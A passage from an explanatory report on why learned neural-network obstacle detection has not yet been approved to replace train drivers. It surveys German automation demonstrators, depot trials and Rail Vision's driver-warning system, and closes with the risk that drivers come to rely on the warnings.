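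The demonstration also did not test learned perception. Meller and colleagues report that AutomatedTrain uses no AI for obstacle detection. Siemens Mobility, which took part in both projects, carried over the ODD method from safe.trAIn but not the neural networks. The ARTE project, which studies GoA3 operation on a line in Lower Saxony, also relies mainly on deterministic technology for safety-related functions. These choices suggest that developers who want to run a train soon still avoid having to certify a neural network.

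Other projects limit the surroundings instead. safe.trAIn's overview of German demonstrators places depots and shunting yards among the more constrained settings. One of the demonstrators, AStriD, automated a tram inside its depot. Depots have low speeds and few visitors, and the operator controls who may enter. An operator can gain experience there with a small ODD, but the results provide little evidence of whether the system would detect a person lying on an open line at night.

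Driver assistance avoids the approval problem in another way, by leaving the driver responsible for watching the track. In 2023, for example, Israel Railways ordered ten camera systems from Rail Vision to warn drivers of obstacles ahead.

| Status | Example | What watches for obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Approved for passengers | Nuremberg's driverless metro | A protected route, with detection at stations |
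| Trial | AutomatedTrain | A detector without AI; no passengers |
| Trial | Driverless train on Moscow's Big Circle metro line | Onboard equipment, tested without passengers |
| Research | ARTE | Mainly deterministic technology |
| Research | safe.trAIn | Neural networks in a prototype that never controlled a train in service |
| Advice only | Rail Vision on Israel Railways | The driver, with warnings from the system |

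None of these is a learned perception function approved to replace the driver's view of an open main line. As of September 2025, Röhrig knew of no obstacle detector of any kind that had fully taken over this task. In 2026, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues still described railway AI as limited to functions that safety does not depend on.

An advisory system can enter service sooner because the driver is still watching the track when the network misses someone. This safeguard weakens if drivers learn to wait for the warning. A railway that introduces such a system should therefore measure how often drivers notice obstacles that the network misses, and compare this with how often they noticed similar obstacles before the system was introduced.
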